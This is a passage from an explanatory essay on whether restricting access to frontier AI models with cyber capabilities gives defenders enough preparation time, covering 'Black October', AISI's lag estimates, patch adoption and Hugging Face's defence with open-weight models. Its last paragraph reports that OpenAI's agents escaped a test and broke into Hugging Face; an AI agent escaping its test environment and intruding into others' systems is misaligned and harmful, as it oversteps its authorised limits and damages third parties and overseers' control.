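Hacktron asked why the flaw it tested had led to so little damage, although millions of servers were vulnerable. By 26 October there had been many attempts to exploit it, but there was no convincing public evidence of large-scale attacks. Hacktron suggested that criminals find it hard to make money from most of what they could steal and risk prison for trying, and that open-weight models aren't yet good enough to adapt the attack to each target. Only the second explanation relates to restricted access, so it would be a mistake to credit the restriction for the whole quiet period.

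A burst of alarming news isn't good evidence that a restriction failed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", when critical flaws became public in quick succession. According to Hacktron, researchers with vetted access to closed models made many of the discoveries. Lambert thinks the strain on the people who respond to such flaws looks like the system working.

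### Whether the time is long enough

AISI calls the open-weight lag a preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The Glasswing companies acted, and their operating systems, browsers and network equipment are used almost everywhere. This is a strong argument for restricted release, because one fix at Microsoft can protect more people than thousands of small organizations could by searching for flaws themselves.

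But a fix protects only those who install it, and Mosk could not observe that. Suppose a company needs two months to find and fix a flaw. The table gives the share of users still exposed when attackers get the capability, at either end of AISI's range, depending on how fast people update:

| Time for half the remaining users to update | Still exposed if the delay is 4 months | Still exposed if it is 7 months |
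|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 3% |
| 6 months | 79% | 56% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people can disagree about the same delay. A few months may be nearly enough for browsers, which mostly update themselves, but even seven months leaves most of the danger in place for a hospital with old equipment. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* makes this comparison, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Publishing fixes during the delay can even increase the danger for slow users, because attackers can use every fix to learn where to look.

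Attackers' abilities also keep growing. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By the time defenders finish preparing for one model, they may already be late in preparing for the next. Supporters of restricted release can fairly reply that each new model brings a new period of early access, so defenders stay several months ahead as long as developers keep restricting their best models.

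Defenders stay ahead only if they are among those given access to restricted models. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to a technology executive in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Hugging Face's staff defended it with open-weight models because they couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones. The restriction delayed the company's defense, and the best help available was an open-weight model that critics consider dangerous.
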